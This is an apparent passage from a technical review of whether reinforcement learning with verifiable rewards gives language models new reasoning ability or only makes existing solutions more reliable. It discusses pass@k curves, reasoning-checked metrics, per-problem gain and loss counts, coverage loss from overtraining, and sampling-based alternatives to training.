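The crossing curves compare averages, so they don't show whether the two models solved the same problems. Yue and colleagues listed the solved problems for the 7B model on AIME24. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model 20, with 19 in common, so training gained one problem and lost four. These lists are short, but Yue and colleagues describe the same imbalance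 more generally, with many problems that only the base model could solve and very few that only the trained model could.

Such lists also depend on the number of samples. AceReason-Nemotron-7B's developers trained it with RLVR from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and reported four AIME24 problems that it solved and the starting model missed in 64 samples. When Yue and colleagues sampled the starting model further, it solved three within 1,024 samples and the fourth after 5,120. They published a correct solution to each.

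Yue and colleagues argue for judging the 5,120-sample limit by whether a training run could have found the solution. A run that draws millions of samples might find a solution that the base model produces once in 10,000 or 100,000 tries, but almost certainly not one that it produces once in 10 billion. This is a sensible way to set the limit, although, like the support argument, it treats each problem separately.

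Their remaining evidence that the solutions were already there is a perplexity test. Perplexity measures how unlikely a model finds a text, averaged over its tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(token t | everything before it))

where T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token. Yue and colleagues picked two AIME24 problems at random, drew 16 responses to each from the 7B base model and 16 from its trained version, and computed how unlikely the base model found them all. The trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, so the base model found them quite ordinary.

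This is weak support for the claim that every solution was already present. It covers only two problems, which were picked at random rather than from those that only the trained model could solve. Perplexity is also averaged over all tokens, so one very unlikely step barely changes it. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one idea to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million, that step raises the solution's perplexity by only about 1.4%. The solution would look ordinary by this measure even though the base model would almost never write it.

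### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k counts a sample as a success if the final answer is right. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses become a problem at large k. Uniform random guessing would find the right answer within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Models don't guess uniformly, but a high pass@1024 on AIME still needs other evidence that the model can solve the problems.

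Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning on the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems, and at least one sample had correct reasoning on 24 of them. The trained model also had 25, and at least one sample had correct reasoning on 23. On the image problems, both models had at least one sample with correct reasoning on 7 out of 8.

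For AIME24, they first removed the 12 problems that the 7B base model could occasionally get right when told to answer without reasoning, which left 18. The base model solved seven of these less than 5% of the time. One of the seven was ambiguous because the solution skipped steps, and five of the other six had at least one correct solution. The trained model had correct solutions to four of six. This sample is much smaller than the one for GSM8K, and it excludes the problems where lucky answers were most likely.

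Deciding what counts as correct reasoning is also harder than it sounds. One of the base model's AIME24 solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct is to a problem about what a town's residents own. The model abandons two attempts because their results are impossible, then starts again with the right formula. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924, when the sum is 2,024, and later uses 805 where it should have 905. The two errors cancel, and the final answer of 73 is right. Readers could disagree about whether this counts as correct reasoning, because the method is right but the arithmetic is wrong.

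The main objection to the crossing curves builds on this problem. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that pass@k overstates base models' ability because these models reach many right answers through bad reasoning. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. It uses the pass@k formula but replaces the number of right answers with this stricter count. For example, if 20 of 1,024 samples have the right answer but only one of those also has correct reasoning, then at k = 64 pass@k is about 73% and CoT-Pass@K is about 6%.

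There were too many solutions to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek to check each one three times. They reported results for solutions that passed at least one check, a majority, or all three. They also read some of the difficult cases themselves.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained from it using RLVR on about 17,000 maths problems with whole-number answers. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to k = 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which the base model can't have memorised because they appeared after its training data ended.

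Some of the rejected solutions are bad. In one, the base model assumes that a rhombus is a square and misplaces the intersection of its diagonals, but still gets the correct answer of 480. In another, it sets up a calculation for a tetrahedron with wrong numbers, never carries it out, and states the correct answer of 104. That looks more like memory than luck, since the 2024 contest predates Qwen2.5.

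The judge may reject valid but terse solutions, because its instructions list missing steps as an error. Some of the trained model's lead could therefore come from writing out more steps. The judge may also accept flawed solutions, and the chance of at least one such mistake grows with the number of samples. If it wrongly accepted 5% of flawed solutions, a problem with ten correct answers reached by flawed reasoning would have about a 40% chance of counting as solved. These errors would help whichever model guesses more, so they probably make the trained model's measured lead too small.

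These results don't directly contradict the hand checks, which covered a 7B model and a set of AIME problems that excluded the most guessable ones. After reading both papers, I trust the AIME curves much less, but lucky answers don't explain the crossing on every benchmark. With the stricter measure, the base model still did about as well as the trained one on MATH-500 and AMC23 given enough samples, and training didn't improve results on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between Minerva's physics problems and the training data.

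They also prove that rewarding only final answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's samples reason correctly, and that correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time. In a large group, GRPO then gives samples with correct reasoning an average advantage of about +1.46 and the others about −0.36, so correct reasoning becomes more common. The proof assumes that correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does, and that the group contains both right and wrong answers. It explains how training sharpens a model by making its existing good reasoning more frequent, but doesn't show that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

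The effect also runs out. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model came to answer most of its training questions correctly almost every time. But after 400 steps, the typical share of those correct answers with sound reasoning was only about 70%, according to the final version of their paper (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Once every sample in a group has the right answer, all the advantages are zero, and training can no longer correct the remaining flaws in reasoning.

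### Code, where guessing rarely works

Code gives a cleaner comparison because a program that passes a full set of unit tests is unlikely to be a lucky guess. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in code. After 832 steps of RLVR on 12,000 programming problems, one of their trained models beat its starting model with one sample, but the starting model had broader coverage with 128 samples.

Wen and colleagues report the opposite for two other models. AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, up to k = 1,024 on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench. Skywork-OR1-7B, which other developers trained from the same starting model, also kept its lead on the newest version. The whole difference at large k came from medium and hard problems, because both models could solve nearly all the easy ones.

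On AIME, a maths version of Skywork-OR1 had no clear lead over its starting model at large k, even when Wen and colleagues checked the reasoning. They suspect that distillation had already taught the starting model most of the maths it could learn from rewards for correct answers, whereas running code gave it a new kind of feedback.

RLVR can increase the range of problems a model solves within 1,024 samples, at least in competitive programming, but only some runs do this. The successful and unsuccessful runs differ in their starting models, training data and training recipes, and neither group varied these one at a time. The conclusion that RLVR never adds coverage is too strong, but lucky guesses can't fully explain the cases where coverage fell.

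### What happens to coverage during training

Comparing finished models from different groups can't show when during training coverage falls. Yue and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level maths. Each training step drew eight samples for each of 128 problems. They tested the model on the training problems, on 821 held-out problems from the same collection, and on MATH500.

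| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 / pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 / pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 / pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by two points. On held-out problems, pass@1 more than doubled in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by only 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4 points. Most of the drop in held-out pass@256 came after most of the gain in pass@1, which suggests that overtraining is at least part of the cause.

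The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO and five alternatives (PPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO). On the held-out problems, the trained models' pass@1 ranged from 23.8% to 28.1%, and their pass@256 from 67.0% to 69.7%, compared with a pass@256 of 69.1% for the base model. They emphasise the gap between a trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256, which was more than 40 points for every algorithm. If training is meant to make the base model's rare successes reliable, all six algorithms fell well short of that goal.

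The same figures don't fit the claim that base models always overtake trained ones. At k = 256, all six trained models finished slightly above the base model on MATH500, and three of them did so on the held-out problems. The largest lead was about six problems, so it is fairer to call these results ties. MATH500 also left little room for improvement, since the base model failed on only about 19 of its 500 problems. *MATH-Beyond*, by Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, makes this point about the usual benchmarks. With 1,024 samples, existing base models already solve nearly all of MATH-500 and AIME 2024, so a trained model has almost no new problems left to solve.

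One possible reason coverage fell is that training makes a model's samples more alike. A commenter in the online discussion *Tsinghua paper does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity* points out that many varied samples from a slightly worse model can beat many similar samples from a better one. A base model could therefore have higher coverage at large k even if training had taught the other model something new.

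Yue and colleagues tested part of this explanation by raising the trained model's temperature (from 0.6 to 0.9 on AMC23) until its output was as random as the base model's. Coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. However, temperature acts on one token at a time, so raising it can't fully restore an approach that training has made very unlikely. The test rules out a simple lack of randomness as the full cause but leaves open whether the model lost useful approaches while gaining others.

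Drawing 32 samples per problem during training instead of eight improved pass@128, though the base model still scored higher at large k. That run lasted only 220 steps, so stopping early may explain part of the improvement. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the base model left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse. This is surprising because one would expect the penalty to preserve the base model's variety.

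### Distillation raised the whole curve

Yue and colleagues used distillation to check whether any kind of training can raise pass@k at large k. If none could, the crossing would be little evidence about reinforcement learning in particular. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained by RLVR and with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned from long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The distilled model scored well above the base model at every k. Repeated sampling can therefore detect broader coverage when a model has it, and Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation brings in reasoning patterns that the student lacked.

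Comparing the two small models is a useful control, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning itself is the limitation, because the RLVR model also had only its own samples to learn from. DeepSeek-R1 had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning, so some of the patterns it passed on could have come from that training and others from its pretraining, and the comparison can't separate them.

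In a related experiment within one model family, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B on DAPO-Qwen-32B's solutions to the training questions. The copy nearly matched DAPO-Qwen-32B on AIME, so the solutions evidently contained most of what RLVR had added. Fine-tuning on the base model's own correct answers helped less, although it did start to reduce lucky guessing. DAPO-Qwen-32B had produced the more useful solutions without an outside teacher.

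### Larger models

Nearly all of these comparisons involve models with at most 32 billion parameters and training runs of a few hundred steps. Yue and colleagues don't rule out a different result with larger models and more training data. They planned to compare DeepSeek-V3-Base with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which would address the question above about the teacher. R1-Zero is the right model for this test because it was trained from the base model by reinforcement learning alone, whereas DeepSeek-R1 was also trained on supervised examples.

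In their 2025 NeurIPS talk, Yue and colleagues added a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, which performed close to the best reasoning models of the time. Mistral AI had trained it from an existing model with reinforcement learning, without first showing it reasoning examples. The base model again caught up when k, the number of samples per problem, was large. This makes it less likely that the pattern is limited to small models, though one preliminary comparison can't establish whether it holds with much longer training or on a wider range of problems.

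Yue and colleagues attribute the limit to current methods rather than to reinforcement learning itself. They suggest training on problems at the edge of a model's ability, rewarding intermediate steps, building on earlier attempts instead of starting each sample from scratch, and letting models use tools and outside information. Each would give a model some way to learn from problems it fails to solve with ordinary sampling.

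## Problem-by-problem counts of what training gains and loses

Pass@k doesn't show which problems a model solved, so gains and losses can cancel out. Wu and colleagues give a small example from the 50-question language section of the LiveBench benchmark. With 2,048 samples per question, AceReason-Nemotron-7B and its base model each solved 12 questions, or 24%. Only ten of those questions were the same, so the trained model had gained two and lost two.

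Some of this turnover is due to chance. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem at least once in a batch of samples. If we test the same model twice, there is a 25% chance that it solves the problem only the first time and a 25% chance that it solves it only the second time. Comparing a model with itself would therefore show roughly equal numbers of gains and losses. The counts are evidence of an effect of training when gains and losses differ by more than chance would explain, or when a problem goes from no successes to many.

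Yue and colleagues published lists of solved problems that covered only about 80 problems. Three later studies counted across hundreds or thousands of problems and reached different conclusions about how much the gains matter.

### Gains and losses across 3,404 problems

Wu and colleagues sorted problems into four categories. A problem was kept if both the base model and the trained model solved it at least once, gained if only the trained model did, and lost if only the base model did. The fourth category is problems neither model solved. The figures here come from the revised version of their paper.

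They mainly test two versions of ProRL-1.5B, which NVIDIA trained from the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. ProRL is short for prolonged reinforcement learning. Version 1 trained for 2,000 steps and version 2 for 3,000, while most of the runs discussed so far trained for a few hundred. NVIDIA also took extra measures to keep the samples varied. ProRL's developers reported that training this long lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. Four of them also co-wrote the paper by Wu and colleagues.

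Each model generated 8,192 answers per maths problem (4,096 for the 14B models) and 1,024 or 2,048 per question about code, science, logic or facts. Answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long.

| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
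| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Losses exceeded gains for every model. ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained 48 problems and lost 175, a difference far too large to be chance. The Phi-4 model gained 16 and lost 23, which could easily be chance.

Training lost more maths problems than it gained partly because there were few left to gain. ProRL-1.5B-v2's base model had already solved 1,411 of the 1,547 maths problems. Training gained nine of the remaining 136 (6.6%) and lost 62 of the 1,411 (4.4%), so the rate of gain was somewhat higher than the rate of loss. Outside maths, the base model had failed 705 questions, so a lack of room can't explain the imbalance there. Training gained 5.5% of those questions and lost 9.8% of the ones the base model had solved.

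A model can stop solving a question without having lost a skill. Of the 107 questions outside maths that ProRL-1.5B-v1 lost, 26 came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A model that hasn't learned a fact may still produce the right answer by chance in 2,048 attempts. If training makes it consistently give one wrong answer instead, the question counts as lost even though the model had no knowledge of the answer to lose.

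### The number of samples decides what counts as a gain

Wu and colleagues also tested ProRL-1.5B-v1 on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles that was part of its training data. These results, which are separate from the counts above, show the largest improvements and how much the categories depend on the number of samples. The table gives the percentage of puzzles each model solved.

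| Puzzle | 1 sample, base / ProRL | 1,024 samples, base / ProRL | Most samples tested, base / ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12 / 96 | 98 / 100 | 100 / 100 (2,048) |
| Dice | 0 / 18 | 48 / 100 | 100 / 100 (8,192) |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0 / 88 | 41 / 100 | 90 / 100 (4,096) |
| Boxnet | 2 / 10 | 25 / 37 | 35 / 49 (16,384) |
| Leg counting | 4 / 28 | 40 / 30 | 40 / 30 (1,024) |

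In graph colouring, the model must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. On the hard version, ProRL succeeded on 96% of puzzles with one try and the base model on 12%, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 tries. By the reachability standard, training added no new ability, though it made the model much more reliable.

The dice puzzles are harder to interpret. About half of them would have counted as gained if Wu and colleagues had stopped at 1,024 samples, but none did at 8,192. The base model solved the hardest ones so rarely that a training run with eight or sixteen samples per puzzle would almost never have produced a success.

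Boxnet is the best candidate for a real extension, because ProRL's lead over the base model grew from 11 points at 1,024 samples to 15 points at 16,384. But Boxnet answers must follow a strict data format, so the lead may instead come from formatting. ProRL was trained on Reasoning Gym and had learned the formats its checker accepts, while the base model often wrote correct answers in the wrong form, such as "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" when the checker expected only the right-hand side. Wu and colleagues removed the obvious cases by rewriting the instructions and making the checker more tolerant before counting. They suggest that ProRL may have become better at combining steps that the base model could already do separately, or that some formatting advantage remains, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

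Leg counting, where the model adds up the legs of a list of animals, shows how a loss happens. ProRL solved 28% of the puzzles with one sample, 30% with two, and still 30% with 1,024. The base model solved 4% with one sample but kept solving more puzzles with more samples, and overtook ProRL between 128 and 256 samples.

### Fine-tuning on the same problems

Some loss might be unavoidable in any kind of training. To check this, Wu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 maths problems. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning on written solutions, and the other by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They drew 256 samples per problem on six benchmarks.

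On AIME 2024, the two copies were within one problem of each other. On the other five benchmarks combined, fine-tuning gained 97 problems and lost 46, while reinforcement learning gained 45 and lost 110. Reinforcement learning still scored higher with one sample on some of these benchmarks. On Minerva, it scored 41% with one sample, compared with 36% for fine-tuning, but with 256 samples it scored 55%, compared with 67%.

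Both methods used the same problems, but reinforcement learning used only the final answers, while fine-tuning also needed full solutions. DeepMath-103K comes with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so the fine-tuning was probably distillation, which had already raised the same base model's coverage in the comparison by Yue and colleagues. The result doesn't show that fine-tuning on the model's own solutions would have had the same effect.

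### Finishing, reliability and reach

Counts at thousands of samples are of little use for understanding pass@1, the number developers usually report. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) split the pass@1 gains of 20 released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, into parts to see whether any of the gain came from newly solved problems. Each model started from a "thinking" model, which developers had already tuned to write long reasoning before answering. Yang drew eight samples per problem from every model.

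The split starts from the fact that every test has a token budget, a maximum length for each answer. A model that runs out of tokens before answering scores zero, however good its reasoning was. For a given budget, pass@1 is therefore

pass@1 = share of samples that finish × accuracy of finished samples

and a change in pass@1 divides exactly into two terms:

finishing = change in the share that finish × trained model's accuracy on finished samples

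reliability = base model's share that finish × change in accuracy on finished samples

Suppose the base model finishes 80% of its samples and gets 50% of those right, for a pass@1 of 40%. The trained model finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right, for a pass@1 of 54%. Of the 14-point gain, 6 points (0.10 × 0.60) come from finishing more samples, and 8 points (0.80 × 0.10) come from getting more of the finished samples right.

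Yang then takes out a third part, reach, for problems that the base model seems unable to solve. Let U be the set of problems on which the base model finished all eight samples and got every one wrong, and let U′ be the problems on which the trained model did the same. With n problems in the test,

reach = (1/n) × (sum over U of the trained model's pass@1 − sum over U′ of the base model's pass@1)

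The subtraction corrects for luck, because eight samples often miss a problem that a model can sometimes solve. If the two models were identical, each would still appear to solve some problems that the other couldn't, and the two sums would roughly cancel. Yang calculates finishing and reliability on the problems outside U and adjusts reliability for the subtracted term, so that the three parts add up to the full change in pass@1.

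NVIDIA trained ProRL-1.5B-v2 with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. At that limit, ProRL finished 99% of its answers to physics problems, while its base model finished only 45%. ProRL's pass@1 was 17.8 points higher. Finishing added 20.3 points, reliability subtracted 2.6, and reach added none. Reliability fell partly because ProRL finished harder problems. On problems that both models finished, it rose by 2.3 points.

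At budgets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change across the released models. Giving the base models more tokens produced most of the same benefit. Yang selected problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens. At that budget, the trained models got 68% of these problems right and the base models got 44%, but the base models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens.

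For 16 of the 20 models, the base model already finished at least 93% of its physics answers within the training limit. These 16 gained mainly from reliability, which added 3.2 points on average, compared with 0.2 from finishing. Reach never exceeded 2.1 percentage points for any of the 20 models on any of the four test sets, two in physics and two in maths.

### Which new solutions hold up

Yang also checked the 144 cases where only the trained model had solved a physics problem, counting a problem again if a different trained model solved it. For 121 of these, Yang drew 56 more samples per case from the base model, which solved 87. Yang then generated fresh answers from both models for the remaining 34 and read them. In 22 cases it was no longer true that only the trained model succeeded, in nine the base model's answer was right but in a form the checker had rejected, and three held up.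 Yang read the other 23 cases without drawing the extra samples, and two more held up, for a total of five of the 144, or 3.5%.

Yang also checked whether the trained model used steps that the base model lacked, taking 40 problems that the base model had solved in one to four of eight tries and the trained model had solved more often. A language model compared a correct solution from the trained model with a failed one from the base model, without knowing which was which, and named the step that made the difference. In 12 cases, the solutions differed only in the form of the answer or how the checker had graded it, and in two more the named step did not matter. The remaining 26 steps all appeared in the base model's samples too. In 17 cases, one of the base model's wrong solutions stated the step but failed to carry it through.

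This fits the idea that training makes a model apply its existing knowledge more consistently, but the evidence has important gaps. One author checked only a sample of the machine's readings for an earlier test and none of the searches for missing steps. Finding the same step in another sample also doesn't show that the base model could put together a whole solution.

The definition of reach is another weak point, because it excludes a problem if even one of the base model's eight samples runs out of tokens. At the token limits used in training, between a tenth and a third of the models' gains came from problems that the base model never got right but also didn't always finish. With 64,000 tokens, the base models solved fewer than half of those problems that the trained models got right. If Yang had counted all such problems as unsolved, ProRL-1.5B-v2's reach would have been 6.7 points instead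 of zero.

The main physics set also limited how many new successes could appear, because Yang had kept only problems that another 8-billion-parameter model could sometimes solve. Yang therefore added 671 physics problems without that filter. The 7B base model failed 310 of them on all eight finished tries. Each of its three trained versions solved only five to seven of those 310 on at least half of its tries.

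Larger models seemed to show slightly more reach, but the 32B model's reach fell from 1.3 points to 0.4 when Yang used a more lenient grader, so it is still unclear whether reach grows with size. The test sets also exclude the kinds of puzzles on which ProRL improved most.

### When further training stops helping

Yang's results suggest that new solutions are rare. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that training does produce new solutions, but that too much training on solved problems destroys more solutions than it creates.

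Their argument begins with the formula for pass@k. If a problem has a success probability p, then raising p slightly raises its pass@k by

k × (1−p)^(k−1)

for each unit of increase in p. At k = 256, this is 256 when p is zero. Now suppose that one of eight training samples is correct, which suggests that p is about 1/8. The chance of failing 256 times in a row is then (7/8)^256, or about one in 700 trillion, and the benefit of raising p further has fallen to 4 × 10⁻¹³. For the purpose of pass@256, the problem is finished, but ordinary training keeps working on it.

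One success in eight samples is weak evidence about a problem's success rate p. A problem with p = 0.01 gives exactly one success in eight about 7% of the time, and its pass@256 is only 92%. Yuan and colleagues account for this uncertainty by averaging over all success rates, treating each as equally likely before sampling. The expected benefit is then about 32 times as large for a problem with no successes in eight as for a problem with one. Nearly all the direct benefit to pass@256 therefore still comes from problems that the model failed every time.

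Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on about 7,500 problems from MATH. The share of those problems on which it got at least seven of eight samples right rose from 16% early in training to 64% by the end. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 (accuracy with a single sample) on OlympiadBench and Minerva barely moved, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 samples) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

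Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with DAPO. On OlympiadBench, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 by step 30. By step 300, some of the early gains had disappeared, and the totals were five gained and 61 lost.

To find out which problems cause the damage, Yuan and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each of four groups of problems, those with zero, one, four and eight successes in eight samples. Training only on the zero-success problems raised pass@256 above the base model on the harder benchmarks. Training on the other groups tended to lower it, and the losses grew with the number of successes.

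Standard GRPO provides no training signal on problems where every sample fails, so Yuan and colleagues instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1. The model never saw a correct answer to these problems, but training made its usual wrong answers less likely, which left more probability for other answers. The model could also have solved many of these problems before training if given more samples. Even if it would get at least one correct answer in 99% of batches of 256 samples, all eight samples in a smaller batch would fail about 87% of the time.

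The saturation argument, like the support argument, treats each problem separately and leaves out the effect of shared weights. But any gain on a held-out benchmark must come from training on other problems. The experiments with separate success counts are therefore better evidence than the formula, although they cover only one model and one training set.

### Are the gained problems real?

Yuan and colleagues tracked individual problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench, three benchmarks that weren't part of training. The base model had failed 265 of the 976 problems in all 256 samples. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of those 265 at least once. By the end of training, it solved only 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems the base model could solve.

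Most of the gains were thin. Of the 70 early ones, 43 rested on a single correct sample out of 256. Yuan and colleagues worked out how often luck alone would produce such a change. If c correct samples turn up across two batches of 256 and the success rate hasn't changed, the chance that all of them fall in the second batch is

C(256, c) / C(512, c)

This is 50% for one correct sample, 25% for two, 3% for five and less than 1% for seven. Only three of the 70 early gains had five or more correct samples.

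Because the study tested 976 problems, even a result with a 3% chance on each problem should sometimes occur by luck. For an unchanged model, the chance of no successes in the first batch and at least five in the second is at most about 0.9%, whatever the problem's success rate, and the same limit applies to the reverse. Luck should therefore produce, on average, at most about nine gains of this kind and nine losses. At the end of training, there were three such gains, which could be luck, and 32 such losses, many of which must be real.

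The trained model solved 68 of the 265 problems at two or more consecutive checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), which is somewhat better evidence than a single success. But the base model would also solve some of the 265 given another 256 tries, because its first batch might have been unlucky. A second batch of base-model samples on the same problems would be the natural control.

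The same caution applies to the method that Yuan and colleagues built on their argument. It puts most of the training weight on problems with no successes and ignores those that the model solves at least half the time. On AIME 2025, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, but the benchmark has only 30 problems, so the gain is three problems in a single training run. On the much larger OlympiadBench and Minerva, the method's pass@256 was within 0.2 points of the base model's, while plain reinforcement learning lost 9.8 points on OlympiadBench and 8.5 on Minerva. These results support the method much more strongly as a way to prevent losses than as a way to make new problems solvable.

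Stopping early is a simpler option. In a related run, pass@256 on Minerva was 79.4% after five epochs and 77.9% after 20, compared with 80.9% for the base model. Pass@1 was about three points lower after five epochs than after 20.

### Why rare solutions disappear

In theory, coverage doesn't have to fall. Wu and colleagues prove that an ideal version of reinforcement learning, which uses exact probabilities and treats each problem separately, multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor. That factor is never less than one, so pass@k can't fall. The losses must come from how real training differs from this ideal, mainly that it uses a small number of samples and that all problems share the same weights.

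*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) combines the two into one account. The problems most at risk are ones the base model rarely solves but would probably solve within a few hundred tries. GRPO seldom gets a learning signal from them because of the exploration bottleneck. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the shared weights, which can make the rare solution even rarer before training rewards it.

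Zhou tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on olympiad-level maths. On these rare-success problems, pass@256 fell by an average of 39 points across three runs. For problems that the base model had failed in all eight samples, Zhou then replaced the reward for correct answers with a penalty for drifting from the base model. The loss disappeared, and overall pass@256 rose to 73.0%, compared with 68.3% for ordinary GRPO and 69.1% for the base model. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because Zhou's counts of lost problems are inconsistent, with 654 among the rare-success problems but only 201 among all problems.

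Yuan and colleagues train hardest on problems with no successes and stop training on the easy ones, whereas Zhou trains normally on the easy problems and keeps the model from changing on the hard ones. Both methods kept more coverage than ordinary training, so training on solved problems may be harmful only when nothing protects the rare solutions to other problems.

Less random text doesn't fully explain the disappearance. Wu and colleagues measured randomness using entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more options. After ProRL training, the entropy of individual token choices rose from 0.44 to 0.52, but the entropy of final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. That fall is roughly equivalent to going from 3.7 equally likely answers to fewer than two. This helps explain why Yue and colleagues couldn't restore coverage by raising the temperature.

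Variety can also shrink before reinforcement learning begins. Aphale and Liu, in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, gave a 3-billion-parameter coding model increasing amounts of supervised fine-tuning and then trained each version with GRPO. The best pass@10 these versions could reach fell from 80.6% to 48.1% as fine-tuning increased. Losses that seem to come from reinforcement learning may therefore depend partly on how developers prepared the base model.

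### Where the counts conflict

With many samples, losses usually exceed gains. Wu and colleagues found this for every model they tested, and Yuan and colleagues found four losses for every gain by the end of their run. On Yang's main physics set, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, only the base model solved the problem in 457 cases, and only the trained model did in 392.

Yang's other tests showed small net gains instead. On the 671 unfiltered physics problems, Yang drew 24 more samples wherever only one model in a pair, base or trained, had succeeded. The trained models again solved 162 problems that the base models still failed, and the reverse happened 70 times. On recent competition maths, the figures were 44 and 17. The net gain per pair of models was about five problems in physics and fewer than two in maths.

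The difference in sample counts probably explains most of this conflict. Yang gave each failing model 32 tries at a problem, including the extra draws, while Wu and colleagues allowed thousands. Because the curves cross, a trained model can easily lead at 32 samples and trail at 8,192. With more samples, the base model might also solve many of the problems behind Yang's 162 lasting gains, as it eventually did with the dice puzzles.

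It is harder to tell whether any of the gains are new abilities. Yuan and colleagues gave the base model 256 tries, a fairly demanding test, but accepted a single success from the trained model. Yang required more of the trained model but gave the base model fewer tries. A convincing case would need thousands of failures before training and frequent success afterwards. Hardly any problem in these three studies clearly meets that standard. The closest are Reasoning Gym puzzles such as 20-point graph colouring, where ProRL solved 88% on the first try and the base model still missed 10% after 4,096 tries. ProRL had trained on puzzles from the same collection, so even these results are weak evidence on whether the new skill would carry over to unfamiliar problems.

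## Getting the same gains without training or without correct rewards

Researchers can remove the weight updates, the correct rewards or most of the training problems from reinforcement learning to test what each contributes. If a model's score rises just as much without weight updates, or with rewards unrelated to correctness, the model must already have had most of what the higher score requires, and the usual training probably only sharpened it. If the gain disappears, correct rewards probably taught the model something.

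A substitute for training or for correct rewards can also fail because it is badly designed, so a failure is weaker evidence than a success. A success is evidence only for the benchmark used. With enough samples, base models already solve nearly all of MATH-500, so if a substitute matches a trained model on that benchmark, we learn little about problems the base model never solves.

### Power sampling

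Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, replaced training with a different way of drawing samples. If reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, they reasoned, sampling from an explicitly sharpened version of that model should work about as well. Their target is the power distribution, which came up earlier as the exact solution to one form of self-rewarded training:

p_α(answer) ∝ p(answer)^α

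Here p is the base model's probability for a complete answer and α is a number above 1. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Lowering the temperature has a different effect because it sharpens one token at a time. In the earlier example, the model starts with A 60% of the time, but its most probable answer starts with B. At a temperature of 1/4, it would start with A about 84% of the time, whereas under the power distribution with α = 4, it would start with B about 99% of the time.

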